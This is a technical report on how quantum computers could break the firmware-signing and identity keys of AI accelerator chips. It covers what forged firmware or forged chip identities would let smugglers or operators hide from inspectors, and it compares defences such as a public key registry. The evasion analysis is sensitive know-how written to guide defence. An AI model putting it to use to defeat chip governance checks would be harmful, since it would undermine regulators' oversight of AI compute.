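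Forged code that could use the device identity key could certify an attestation key for any firmware state. Breaking one firmware key would then give the attacker the identity of every chip that ran the forged file. The result would be the same as if both kinds of key were broken, without any quantum computation on an identity key.

An attacker might also obtain the secret that belongs to the approved firmware. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks this secret may be vulnerable to replay and impersonation. After one leak, the attacker could sign false reports for that chip until its measured firmware next changed.

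Public documents do not settle which arrangement NVIDIA uses, and they disagree about which part of the chip does the work:

- Gu and colleagues connect the Device Identity Certificate with the GSP's read-only memory (ROM), which runs before the FMC. That suggests that a forged FMC could not change its own measurement.
- NVIDIA's patents and its staff name different processors, SEC2 and the FSP, as the one that produces the report.
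- In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the reply names the board's external controller as the part that both measures and reports. The reply calls its own account of the start-up order rough, and some boards have no such controller.

The choice between SEC2 and the FSP affects security only if somebody can forge firmware for at least one of them. In that case, the location of the measuring code determines whether the forgery is visible.

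An attacker with only the FMC key would probably be caught, because the GSP's ROM appears to run before the FMC. An attacker who could sign the FSP's own firmware would be more likely to go unnoticed, since the FSP starts earlier and may help set up attestation. These conclusions rest on incomplete evidence. NVIDIA could settle the matter by publishing which code takes each measurement and whether a firmware update can change that code.

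### Approved firmware behind invented reports

If an attacker has broken only identity keys, every real chip still runs NVIDIA's firmware. The ROM still rejects unsigned code, licence checks still stop unlicensed chips, and the meter still counts correctly. But the verifier cannot tell a real chip's report from one the attacker forged.

NVIDIA publishes the approved measurements, so a forger can copy them into a report and sign it with the broken key. The measurements don't prevent this, even though a quantum computer cannot defeat the hash function behind them, because the forger doesn't need to find other code with the same hash.

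If only the identity key is broken, a smuggler can hide where a chip is, as in the Johor example, and a data-centre operator can hide what a chip has been doing. Neither can make the chip skip a rule that its firmware enforces. If the chip's design follows Google's profile, the attacker also cannot open sealed data, because breaking the identity key does not reveal the device secret from which the chip derives its sealing key.

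The one gap is that an owner can install an older, genuine release from before a restriction existed without forging a firmware signature. Attestation would normally reveal the old version, but a forger can sign a report that shows the latest one. The only remaining defence is the chip's version counter.

### Forged reference values

The protection that measurement provides also depends on a third key, which signs the list of reference values and is separate from the firmware-signing keys and the chip's identity key. An attacker who forges that key's signature can add the hash of the forged firmware to the list. The verifier then accepts the firmware, even though the chip's report is accurate and all its signatures are genuine.

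NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*, which covers its networking products, describes three levels of keys behind these lists: a root, an authority for each type of product and a signer for the file itself. NVIDIA publishes the certificates for all three, so an attacker has their public keys. The GPU's lists also have a separate certificate chain. A verifier fetches one file for the firmware stored on the card and another for the driver's release, and checks a signature on each. An attacker who had forged only the FMC would probably need to replace only the driver's file, since the FMC ships with the driver.

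The attacker also has to get the false list to the inspector. An inspector who downloads the list directly from NVIDIA will receive the genuine one, unless the attacker can intercept the connection or has broken into NVIDIA's service. The attacker can easily pass a false list to an inspector who accepts the files from the operator, perhaps because the data centre has no internet connection. Two inspectors who compared their lists would detect a forgery sent to only one of them.

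An inspector could avoid relying on the signature by working out the expected measurements independently. CENSUS did this for parts of a virtual machine on Google's cloud by rebuilding the software and matching the values exactly. It could not do the same for Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine, because Intel provided no official way to reproduce it. For NVIDIA's closed firmware, an inspector could perhaps hash the released files and look for values on the approved list that match none of them. That would catch a forged list, but would not show what the released firmware does.

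Forged reference values are of limited use without forged firmware, because the chip still won't run code with a bad signature. An attacker could still put a withdrawn but genuine release back on the list of accepted values, or remove good values so that a rival's chips fail inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the related problem that a government may not trust the company that designed the chips, since the designer can sign any firmware it likes. NVIDIA also signs the reference values and certifies the chips' identities, so a government that distrusts NVIDIA cannot rely on either kind of key, and post-quantum signatures would not change that.

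### An inspector with 10,000 chips to check

Suppose an agreement allows a company with 10,000 H100s to use 2 million chip-hours a month for AI training. That is 200 hours per chip, out of 720 in a 30-day month. The meter in each chip's firmware counts the training hours, and the chip signs the total. An inspector reads the signed totals at the end of the month.

The company cheats by using 1,000 chips for training around the clock. Those chips run for 720,000 hours in total and the other 9,000 run for 1.8 million, so the true total is 2.52 million. The company wants every report to show 200 hours.

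The agreement could rely on the reports alone, or the firmware could also stop each chip from training after 200 hours. The last two columns of the table give the true training hours under each version.

| Case | What the inspector sees | Reports only | Firmware also stops the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither broken | 10,000 passing reports that add up to the true total | 2.52 million, and the breach is visible | 2 million |
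| Firmware key only, measuring step out of reach | 9,000 passing reports and 1,000 with unknown measurements | 2.52 million | 2.52 million |
| Firmware key only, forged code controls the measuring step | 10,000 passing reports, 2 million hours | 2.52 million | 2.52 million |
| Firmware and reference-value keys | 10,000 passing reports, 2 million hours | 2.52 million | 2.52 million |
| Identity keys only | 10,000 passing reports, 2 million hours | 2.52 million | 2 million |
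| Both firmware and identity keys | 10,000 passing reports, 2 million hours | 2.52 million | 2.52 million |

The inspector can use the unknown measurements to work out how large the problem could be. The 9,000 passing chips account for 1.8 million hours, and the other 1,000 account for at most 720,000, so the true total is between 1.8 million and 2.52 million hours. If another 50 chips had repaired memory and an old driver, the inspector would at first see 1,050 failures, and upgrading the driver would reduce that to 1,000.

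If the company restarted the 1,000 chips with approved firmware before each monthly report, the inspector would see no failures. Surprise requests would be much harder to evade. Suppose the 1,000 chips run forged firmware half the time, and the inspector sends requests to 100 randomly chosen chips at random moments. Each request has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a chip that is running forged firmware, so the inspector has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one.

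If only the identity keys are broken, the meters in the 1,000 busy chips still correctly record 720 hours. The company keeps those chips from answering the inspector and uses an ordinary server to answer in their place with invented totals. Computing 1,000 device identity keys at an hour each would take about six weeks. If the inspector had no record of the chips' original keys, the company could instead break one manufacturer certificate key in about an hour.

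The firmware enforces its 200-hour limit without any report to the inspector, so a company that can forge only identities cannot exceed it. If the company can also forge firmware, it can remove the limit and train on all 10,000 chips for the whole month, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours.

The inspector would then need evidence that does not depend on signatures. One source is the electric current that a GPU draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used it to detect all 188 episodes of training hidden among other declared work. A site visit can also help, because it may show that a building is too small for the declared number of chips (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

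### Which governance features still work

Some features depend on both kinds of key. For example, a regulator might renew a chip's licence only if the chip passes a location check. A smuggler with the chip's identity key could pass the check with a decoy, receive the licence and load it onto the real chip abroad. The chip would enforce the licence correctly, but the regulator would have issued it on false evidence.

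A limit on cluster size has a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which each chip exchanges data only with an approved number of others, after checking their cryptographic identities. An attacker who broke an approved chip's identity key could make another machine pose as that chip and pass data between two groups that are supposed to stay separate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could link clusters in this way.

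A location check measures how long a reply takes, and forged firmware cannot make a signal travel faster. But the firmware might copy the chip's current attestation key to a decoy server. The certificate for that key contains the forged code's hash, so the verifier would detect the forgery if it checked the hash as well as the timing.

Forged firmware is less of a threat to a fleet count. Even if the forged code could use the device identity key, it could not create an identity for a new chip, because that requires NVIDIA's signature. A licence check built into the computing circuits depends only on the regulator's licence-signing key, not on the firmware or identity keys.

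In the table, "alarm" means that the verifier receives an unknown measurement. This happens only if forged code cannot reach the measuring step or the device identity key, the reference values are genuine, and the request arrives while the forged firmware is running.

| Feature | Neither broken | Firmware key only | Identity keys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforced on the chip** | | | | |
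| Licence check in firmware | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Licence check in the computing circuits | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Licence check in firmware, with renewal after a passing location check | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cluster limit in firmware | Works | Fails | Other machines can pose as approved chips | Fails |
| **Dependent on a remote report** | | | | |
| Check for approved firmware | Works | Alarm | Fails | Fails |
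| Workload report | Works | Alarm | Fails | Fails |
| Location check | Works | Works, or alarm if the attacker copies the attestation key | Fails | Fails |
| Fleet count | Works as a minimum | Works as a minimum | Fails | Fails |

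## Does keeping device public keys unpublished buy time?

A chip in service cannot replace the identity key in its fuses, so its manufacturer has no direct way to protect that key from a quantum computer. One cheap proposal is to stop handing out the public half. The argument runs as follows:

1. Shor's algorithm computes a private key from its public key, so an attacker without the public key has nothing to compute from.
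2. Manufacturers and verifiers can keep device public keys away from attackers.
3. Nobody can therefore impersonate a chip until its public key leaks, even if a large enough quantum computer already exists.

Shor's algorithm needs the public key. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing digital identities, relies on this fact. Owners publish only a hash of the next public key they plan to use, so an attacker would have to reverse the hash before running Shor's algorithm. It is much less clear whether anyone can keep the public keys of AI chips hidden, or whether an attacker would need them.

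### Public keys that have to stay public

A chip needs the firmware's public key to check firmware, and a verifier needs the root certificate to check a certificate chain. If NVIDIA stopped shipping that key with the driver, or withdrew its Root, Provisioner or Model certificates, nobody could check the signatures that depend on them.

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a certificate for the H100's generation, with its 384-bit elliptic-curve public key. The certificate belongs to a service that tells verifiers whether NVIDIA has revoked a reference-value certificate. It was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026, so a quantum computer that takes three months per key could have broken its key long before the certificate expired. The certificate that replaces it must also be public.

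A regulator's licence-signing key is in the same position. Petrie's off-switch design hardwires the public half into every chip.

An attacker who breaks the Provisioner key can certify identities of their own without needing any device's public key. If a verifier accepts any valid certificate chain, hiding device public keys adds no delay, because the attacker has to break only the Provisioner key, and NVIDIA publishes its public half.

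Hiding device public keys can therefore help only if the verifier has its own record of which key belongs to which chip. The attacker would then have to break the device identity key itself, and would need the public key to do so.

### Who has a device's public key

Public keys normally need no protection, so companies copy them freely. The public half of a device identity key reaches at least these parties:

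| Party | How it gets the key |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Records it at manufacture |
| Companies that handle the chip before delivery | Can power it up and request its certificate |
| The owner, including a cloud operator | Asks the chip through the driver |
| A customer who rents the chip | Receives the certificates with the attestation report |
| Verification services | Receive the certificates with each request |

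As many as ten parties may have access to a secure chip on its way from the factory to the buyer, according to *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, an article by the blockchain research company Flashbots. Anyone else who knows which chip to ask about may be able to get its public key from NVIDIA's public Device Identity Service.

The certificates travel widely in normal use. For example, the client software for Intel's attestation service collects a report and a certificate chain from every GPU on a machine and sends them to Intel, which forwards them to NVIDIA. One request can cover eight GPUs. Customers can also run the verifier themselves, and it then contacts NVIDIA only for reference values and revocation status. A revocation query identifies a certificate by its serial number, so it doesn't reveal the key.

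Renting a GPU is the easiest way for a stranger to get its public key. A rival who rents one for an hour can save its certificates until a quantum computer is available. Valsorda notes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Collecting public keys to forge signatures later takes much less storage, since 10,000 P-384 public keys fit in a megabyte.

Petersson finds the same habits with hardware login keys. Websites store their users' public keys, and copies may end up in backups and logs. Each additional holder makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each holder had an independent 5% chance per year of leaking its list, the chance of no leak in five years would be about 8% with ten holders and 60% with two.

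Keeping the keys from strangers would therefore take several changes:

- NVIDIA would have to close its public endpoint.
- Verifiers would have to delete certificates after each check. That conflicts with keeping old reports as evidence, because an archived report is worthless without its certificates.
- Customers would have to receive a verdict instead of certificates. The sample result in Intel's documentation is already close to this. It lists the chip's model, unique number, firmware versions and the outcome of each check, but not its public key.
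- Reports would have to travel under post-quantum encryption. Otherwise an attacker could record the traffic and use a quantum computer to open it later. Valsorda puts this kind of encryption first among the things to replace.

### Recovering a public key from a signature

Withholding certificates is not enough to hide public keys if signatures still circulate. Section 4.1.6 of SECG's *SEC 1 Ver. 2.0*, an industry standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, gives a method for computing a signer's public key from one ECDSA signature and the message it covers. One ordinary use of the method is to let devices on slow connections leave public keys out of their certificates.

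To sign a message, the owner of private key k hashes it to a number e, picks a random number t and computes the point R = [t]P, where P is the curve's base point. The signature is a pair of numbers. One is r, the x-coordinate of R. The other is s = (e + rk)/t, calculated modulo the number of points on the curve. Rearranging these gives the public key:

Q = r⁻¹([s]R − [e]P)

Anyone with the message and the signature knows everything on the right-hand side except R. They know its x-coordinate, r, which two points on the curve share, so there are two candidates for R and two for the public key. The standard allows for further candidates, but on P-384 the chance that any exist is negligible.

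A second signature by the same key settles which candidate is right. The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 1, with arithmetic modulo 5, has 7 points. Take P = (0, 1) and k = 3, so the public key is [3]P:

| | First signature | Second signature |
|---|---|---|
| Hash e | 1 | 2 |
| Signature (r, s) | (1, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Possible R | [2]P or [5]P | [3]P or [4]P |
| Possible public key | [3]P or [2]P | [3]P or [5]P |

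Only [3]P appears in both columns.

On an AI chip, the device identity key signs the Attestation Certificate. If the chip uses ECDSA, anyone with that certificate can narrow the device's public key to two candidates without seeing the Device Identity Certificate. An attacker could tell which is correct from the chip's next Attestation Certificate, issued after a firmware update. With only one certificate, the attacker could run Shor's algorithm on both candidates, which at worst doubles the work. An attacker can recover the attestation public key from an attestation report in the same way.

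Preventing this would require keeping the chip's signatures, or the messages they cover, as secret as the public keys. Hiding the certificates while sending signed reports unencrypted would achieve very little.

### An owner can ask the chip

These precautions are aimed at strangers, but in most governance cases the suspect is the chip's owner. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in its paper on location checks that a method must withstand people with a strong motive to misreport chips they possess. Their motives include hiding smuggling, avoiding a remote shutdown and evading taxes. Under the IAPS proposal, owners make verifiable claims about their own chips, so they handle the evidence themselves.

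The smuggler in the Johor example would request the chip's certificate before shipping the chip to Shenzhen. That takes a moment, and anyone who controls the host computer can do it. Secrecy would delay this attacker only if the chip withheld its public key even from its owner.

A manufacturer could try to build that refusal into new firmware. The chip would encrypt each report and its certificates to the regulator's post-quantum key, and the owner would pass on data they could not read. This has several weaknesses on chips already in service:

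- The owner may have saved the certificate before the update, and nothing can take it back.
- The owner can read the device's public key directly from the memory chip on the card.
- The owner could return to an older release that still answers in the clear, unless the version counter prevents it.
- An honest owner could no longer check their own chips without the regulator's help.

The regulator's public key would leak through its signatures. In the main version of Petrie's off-switch, the chip's owner sees both the random numbers and the licences, which are ECDSA signatures on those numbers. Two licences are enough to recover the key, even if nobody publishes it or reads it out of the chip.

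Hardware fingerprints like those Tee and Happel tested avoid the problem, because they would be no weaker if the owner learned the chip's public key.

### Bitcoin's hidden public keys

Bitcoin is the closest working precedent, because it has hidden many of its users' public keys behind hashes for most of its history. It ties each payment to a key that the recipient controls. The earliest standard form of payment put the recipient's public key in the public record, but the form that soon replaced it records only a hash of the key. The recipient reveals the key when spending the money, so that the network can check the signature.

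Babbush and colleagues distinguish two attacks on such a system. An "at-rest" attack targets a public key that has been visible for days or longer, while an "on-spend" attack targets a key in the minutes between its owner revealing it and the network recording the payment. Hashing prevents at-rest attacks on keys that have never appeared in public, but not on-spend attacks.

They estimate that a fast quantum computer could derive a 256-bit key about nine minutes after seeing it. The attack succeeds if the network doesn't record the payment first. New blocks of payments arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within nine minutes is e^(−9/T), where T is the average gap in minutes. The success rates that Babbush and colleagues give fit this formula:

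| Currency | Average gap between blocks | Chance of a successful on-spend attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 10 minutes | just under 41% |
| Litecoin | 2.5 minutes | under 3% |
| Zcash | 75 seconds | less than 1 in 1,300 |
| Dogecoin | 1 minute | less than 1 in 8,000 |

Exposing a key only briefly therefore gives real protection, even against a fast machine. Babbush and colleagues say that if slow machines arrive before fast ones, the first defence should be to stop reusing keys and to expose them as little as possible.

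Even so, about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of the total, already have visible public keys. Only 1.7 million of those are in the earliest output type. Much of the rest is exposed because people kept using an address after spending from it, or because an output type introduced in 2021 once again records the public key on the blockchain.

A Bitcoin owner can spend once and move the remaining money to a new key. An AI chip exposes the public half of its device identity key at its first attestation and has to keep using that key, which puts it in the same position as a Bitcoin user who carelessly reuses one. An attacker has a minute to break the key behind a Dogecoin payment, but has the rest of the chip's service life to break its identity key.

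Regular key changes would bring chips closer to the careful Bitcoin users. KERI users publish the hash of the next key before they retire the current one, so each key is exposed for a limited time. Caliptra, the open design for a root of trust, supports a small step in this direction. According to the Open Compute Project, it can derive a second identity key from random data that the owner burns into fuses when the device arrives, so nobody who handled the device earlier can have seen the public half of that key. This protects a cloud operator from outsiders, but it doesn't help a regulator, because the owner still learns the public key. A new chip designed to change its identity key regularly could just as well carry a post-quantum key.

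### The time needed for 10,000 device keys

Even after every device public key has leaked, the attacker has to break them one at a time. This sets a minimum delay that does not depend on keeping the keys unpublished.

For a fast machine, 35 minutes per P-384 key is a reasonable low estimate. Half of the computation depends only on the curve, so a machine can do that half before it has the public key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine "primed" in this way needs 9 to 12 minutes for a 256-bit key, and P-384 takes about 3.5 times as long. By the same factor, a slow machine that needs 26 days for a 256-bit key would need 91 days for P-384.

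Some designs fall in between. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) cites an estimate that a machine with 126,133 cat qubits would take 9 hours to break a 256-bit key. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits that suppress one type of error in hardware. The same scaling gives about 32 hours for P-384.

| Machine | One manufacturer certificate key | 100 device keys | 1,000 device keys | 10,000 device keys |
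|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 35 minutes per key | 35 minutes | 2.4 days | 24 days | 8 months |
| Cat qubits, 32 hours per key | 32 hours | 4 months | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| Slow, 91 days per key | 91 days | 25 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The attacker has one machine, which runs without a break and succeeds every time. Ten machines would cut every time for device keys by a factor of ten.
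- The attacker already has all the public keys.
- Every key is on P-384, and P-384 takes 3.5 times as long as a 256-bit curve on every type of machine.
- The fast machine can reuse its preparation from one key to the next. If it has to prepare again for each key, a key takes about an hour, and 10,000 take 14 months.

The reuse assumption may be too cautious. Babbush and colleagues describe a method by Litinski in which one prepared state serves nine keys and several computations share the division steps, which take many gates. It reduces the gates needed per key from about 200 million to 50 million. The full version needs about 27,000 logical qubits, many times more than a single attack needs, so the first machines are unlikely to use it.

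The table would also be wrong if the discoveries behind the NSA's advisory led to a practical attack on P-384 with ordinary computers. Hiding public keys would help in the same way, since the attacker would still need a public key to compute the private key. But the attacker might no longer have to break each key separately. With the best published classical method, breaking 10,000 keys on one curve takes only about 100 times as much work as breaking one, because each search can reuse results from the others. Petersson notes that nobody has said whether the new attack can reuse work in this way.

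### A registry that can be public

Secrecy and integrity protect against different forgeries. Secrecy keeps an attacker from seeing a chip's public key, while integrity keeps an attacker from changing the verifier's record of which keys are genuine. That record can have integrity even if every key in it is public.

The record can be a registry that lists each chip's identity number and a hash of its device public key. When a chip reports, the verifier does the following:

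1. It checks the certificate chain and the signatures as usual.
2. It hashes the device public key in the certificate.
3. It accepts the report only if that hash appears in the registry under the same identity number.

A phantom chip would fail at the last step, and so would a new key that an attacker had certified under a real chip's number. To pass, the attacker would need a different key whose hash is on the list, and even a quantum computer could not feasibly find one.

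The registry would be just as effective against phantoms if it listed the public keys themselves and everyone could read it. Hashing the keys only prevents the registry from leaking them.

| Measure | Phantoms and newly certified keys | Impersonation with a broken device key |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys kept secret, no registry | Not stopped | Delayed, but the attacker can certify a new key instead |
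| Public registry of device public keys | Stopped | Not delayed by secrecy |
| Public registry of hashed keys | Stopped | Delayed for keys that have not leaked elsewhere |

The registry has to be complete before anyone can break a manufacturer's certificate key. After that, a valid certificate would no longer prove that a chip belongs in the registry, and the registry's keeper would need factory or delivery records to add a chip.

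With a registry of device public keys, an attacker has to break one key per chip instead of a single key for the whole fleet. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, that raises the time on a fast quantum computer from 35 minutes to 8 months. Publishing the registry would not shorten this, because 8 months is the time for an attacker who already has every public key.

Cankaya proposes something similar in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips, almost certainly keeps a record of the identifier burned into each one. Cankaya wants TSMC to combine the entries into a single hash, as in the scheme for dating old attestation reports, and to publish a new hash with every batch. The entries would stay private, and TSMC could show them to inspectors when necessary. If anyone altered the record afterwards, including an insider working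 for smugglers, it would no longer match the published hash. Cankaya argues that TSMC should do this now, because a record that predates a dispute is easier to believe.

An attacker could forge a chip's identity by copying its identifier, so each entry should also include a hash of the chip's device public key, which NVIDIA would have to supply.

The hashing also needs some care, because these identifiers typically encode the production lot, the wafer and the position on the wafer. Somebody could guess likely identifiers and compare their hashes with any hashes that TSMC revealed. Adding random data to each entry before hashing prevents this. Device public keys are too unpredictable to guess.

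The record would still be false if TSMC had left chips out from the start. Cankaya thinks this is unlikely, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it. The record also shows only which chips exist, not where they are now.

A certificate that the operator issues for each chip on delivery does much the same job as a registry, but the device must store it. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network adapter has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but the external security controllers in NVIDIA's newer systems do not support certificates from anyone but NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA (2026). A registry takes no space on the chip, and a list of hashes for a million chips would be only 48 megabytes.

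### What secrecy would cost

Several governance proposals assume that device public keys are available to whoever needs them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attestation scheme in which the device shares its public key externally so that the verifier can check its measurements. Their proposed limit on cluster size would also require every chip to have its neighbours' public keys or certificates.

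*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) goes further and suggests that inspectors examine chips after manufacture and record each approved chip's public key on a public blockchain, so that anyone could look it up without trusting the manufacturer. Recording a hash of each key would work just as well. A user who receives a chip's key could hash it and look for a match, and the blockchain would not expose the keys themselves.

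If device public keys were kept completely secret, only a few approved services could check chips, and everyone else, including customers and foreign governments, would have to trust their answers. Flashbots describes a service that receives a database of public keys collected during manufacturing, checks each signed report against it and issues a certificate if they match.

The service would also be a single point of failure. Intel warns that its service cannot complete a combined check if NVIDIA's is unavailable, and that a long delay may cause the verifier's challenge to expire.

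A verdict needs a signature too, and everyone who relies on it must have the matching public key. If that key is RSA or elliptic-curve, an attacker could break it and forge verdicts for the whole fleet without needing any of the hidden device keys. The service could avoid this by signing with a post-quantum algorithm, which is much easier to adopt in server software than in a fused chip.

### Who gains time, and how much

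Without a registry, nobody gains any. An attacker can break a manufacturer certificate key in 35 minutes on a fast machine or 91 days on a slow one, whether or not device public keys are secret. With a registry, the benefit depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Delay from secrecy | Time to break the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who has never had access to the chip | Until the key or a signature leaks | 35 minutes to 91 days per chip |
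| A former customer, or a company that handled the chip | None, if they saved the certificate | 35 minutes to 91 days per chip |
| The chip's owner | None | 35 minutes to 91 days per chip |

Keeping device public keys unpublished mainly helps a cloud provider or a customer worried about outside impostors. For them, secrecy might last for years if only a few parties hold the keys and all reports travel under post-quantum encryption. One leaked database could expose the keys of a whole fleet, and the leak might go unnoticed.

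Keeping public keys unpublished matters most against a fast quantum computer. A stranger with a slow one could impersonate only four chips a year even with every public key, so hiding the keys would protect few additional chips. A fast one could break all 10,000 keys in eight months, so the missing public keys might be a stranger's only obstacle.

Keeping the public keys unpublished gives a regulator no extra time to catch smugglers or operators hiding their workloads, because these suspects already have the chips. The delay comes entirely from the registry and the speed of the quantum computer. Someone who smuggled 100 chips could break all of the chips' keys in two and a half days on a fast quantum computer, even if NVIDIA had never published any of them.

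## Which forgery to guard against first

A chip maker planning its next design, or a regulator deciding what to fix in chips already sold, may not be able to protect firmware signatures and chip identities at the same time. The table compares the two threats on five points. Identity has two columns because a device identity key covers one chip, while a manufacturer certificate key covers every chip certified under it.

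| | Forged firmware | Identity forged with a device key | Identity forged with a manufacturer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys to break for 10,000 chips of one type | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Access needed | Control of each chip's host computer, at every start | A certificate or a few signatures from each chip | None |
| Can anyone notice? | Yes, through attestation, unless the forged code controls the measuring step | Not from the signature, but perhaps from duplicate answers or an inspection | Only by checking independent records |
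| Can anyone undo it? | Genuine firmware restores one chip, but the broken key may be in the silicon for good | The verifier can reject the key, but the chip then loses its identity | Yes, if somebody kept a record of the genuine chips |
| Who gains most? | An owner who wants to escape a limit | A smuggler or a data thief | A state or company that has to declare its chips |

A chip's owner gains from either forgery, but only forged firmware lets them do more with the chip. A thief with stolen chips that need a licence would want forged firmware, while a thief after a company's AI model would want a forged identity, to obtain the model's decryption keys.

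A rival state is the attacker most likely to have a quantum computer early. Forged firmware would help it most with smuggled chips in its own territory, where the owners would cooperate. Under a treaty, it would gain more from phantom chips.

### The argument for firmware

Code that passes the start-up check controls what runs after it. Attestation may reveal forged firmware through an unknown measurement, but an inspector can act only after the chip has run the firmware.

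The check is also hard to replace. The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) calls firmware signatures "more urgent" because the code that checks them is often difficult to update, which fixes the algorithm for the life of the system. PC makers had the same problem when Boot Guard keys leaked. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises that such devices require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they might still be in use when a capable quantum computer arrives. Requiring them matters because a chip that also accepts RSA signatures is no safer than one that accepts only RSA.

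The draft includes a rule of thumb called Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secure for X years and moving to new algorithms takes Y years, the move has to start before X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old ones. For a chip, X can be its years in service. Suppose a manufacturer needs two years to put a new check into its chips, and each chip stays in use for six. The last chips with the old check would go on sale at the end of 2028 and stay in use until the end of 2034. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that a capable quantum computer could appear within five years. If one appeared at the end of 2031, those chips would be exposed for three years.

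If the firmware check is sound, a manufacturer could in principle also use an update to repair the chip's identity scheme. The update would derive a post-quantum attestation key from a secret in the chip's fuses, and the verifier would record the public half while it could still trust the old identity key. It isn't clear whether NVIDIA's GPUs could support such an update. Repairing the identity scheme first would not fix the firmware check, because the chip would still accept forged code at start-up.

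The NSA's timetable for CNSA 2.0, its list of quantum-resistant algorithms, puts firmware early in the transition. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the agency telling suppliers to start changing firmware signatures immediately, to prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and to use them exclusively by 2030. Suitable algorithms were also ready sooner, because NIST standardised LMS and XMSS, two signature schemes built from hash functions, before its other post-quantum signatures.

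An LMS or XMSS private key consists of many one-time keys, and the signer must never use one of these twice. A manufacturer that signs a few releases a year in a secure facility can keep track of which keys it has used. A chip that answers identity challenges for years would have to keep that count internally, where a fault or a reset could make it reuse a key. The NSA therefore approves LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware. For device identities, its approved algorithms include ML-DSA, a general-purpose post-quantum scheme that doesn't need a count.

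The NSA's early dates show how long firmware takes to fix, but they don't show that forged firmware on AI chips would do more harm than forged identities. The agency was writing for government departments that own their equipment and want to keep attackers out of it. It was not considering an owner who installs forged firmware on purpose, or an inspector who has to trust a distant chip's report. Its main reason for urgency, that the firmware check is hard to replace, applies equally to an identity key in a chip's fuses.

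### The argument for identity

Breaking one manufacturer certificate key undermines location checks, workload reports, fleet counts and checks for approved firmware. The attacker needs nothing from a real chip and might leave no trace. On H100s, a quantum computer would probably also break the identity keys before the firmware key. An inspector could then no longer rely on attestation to reveal forged firmware.

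In NIST's draft, by contrast, Moody and colleagues write that an authentication system stays secure as long as its algorithms are secure when it is used. Attackers who record a login today cannot use it to log in years later, but they can store encrypted data and read it once they have a quantum computer. Organisations may therefore keep using the old algorithms for authentication until a capable quantum computer exists, and must then switch them off.

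That is reasonable advice for a website, which can get a new certificate in minutes, but it suits AI chips badly. Somebody has to know when to switch off, and a government with the first capable machine would have good reason to keep it secret. Switching off would also end remote checks on every chip that has no other identity key. Stored attestation reports are another exception, since forgers could backdate them.

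The best argument for guarding against forged identities first is also the easiest to weaken, because a registry of device public keys makes a broken manufacturer key much less useful. Since NVIDIA keeps each chip's public key, it could also issue new certificates for the existing keys under a post-quantum root, and verifiers could adopt that root through a software update. Both measures work on chips already in service if the companies act before anyone breaks the old manufacturer keys, but they don't protect the device identity keys.

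### Rules on the chip and checks from outside

One reply to both arguments is that the order depends on where a rule is enforced. If the chip itself enforces the rule, for example through a licence check in its firmware, then guarding against forged firmware should come first, because a forged identity cannot switch the check off. The warning that one broken manufacturer key defeats every remote check matters little to a regulator that does not use remote checks.

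If a verifier outside the chip enforces the rule, guarding against forged identities should come first. Forged firmware controls everything above it on the chip, but not the landmark that times a location check, which is outside the chip. Workload reports depend on both kinds of key, but a sound identity can at least expose forged firmware.

The reply works well for a regulator choosing checks for chips that exist now. The Chip Security Act, for example, relies on knowing where chips are, so its pings need secure identities more than secure firmware. The reply helps a chip designer much less, because a chip on sale in 2028 may face rules that nobody has written yet. Congress could begin with location checks and add licences three years later, but the chip would still have the same ROM and fuses.

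For chips already sold, protecting identity should therefore come first, because verifiers and manufacturers can build a registry without changing any hardware, while a start-up check in ROM may be impossible to fix. For new chips, the designer should include post-quantum protection for both identity and firmware. If there is time for only one, it should be the firmware check, because LMS is ready, checking its signatures takes little more than hashing, and later updates can add a better attestation key.

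### The deadlines as of December 2026

No current deadline was written with AI chips in mind. Governments have mostly put encryption ahead of signatures because of the danger to stored data. Suppliers have done the same. A study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, found that post-quantum key exchange was already in products while signatures lagged behind (summarised in Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*).

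NIST published the final version of its transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October. It has separate sections for code signing, which includes firmware, and for user and machine authentication, the closest heading to device identity. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). In the report's draft, "deprecated" meant that an organisation may still use an algorithm but has to weigh the risk.

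The draft of NIST IR 8547 proposed deprecating only signatures at the 112-bit security level, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. That left out RSA-3072 and P-384, the stronger algorithms that NVIDIA's chips are known or likely to use. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the final report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, so it covers both.
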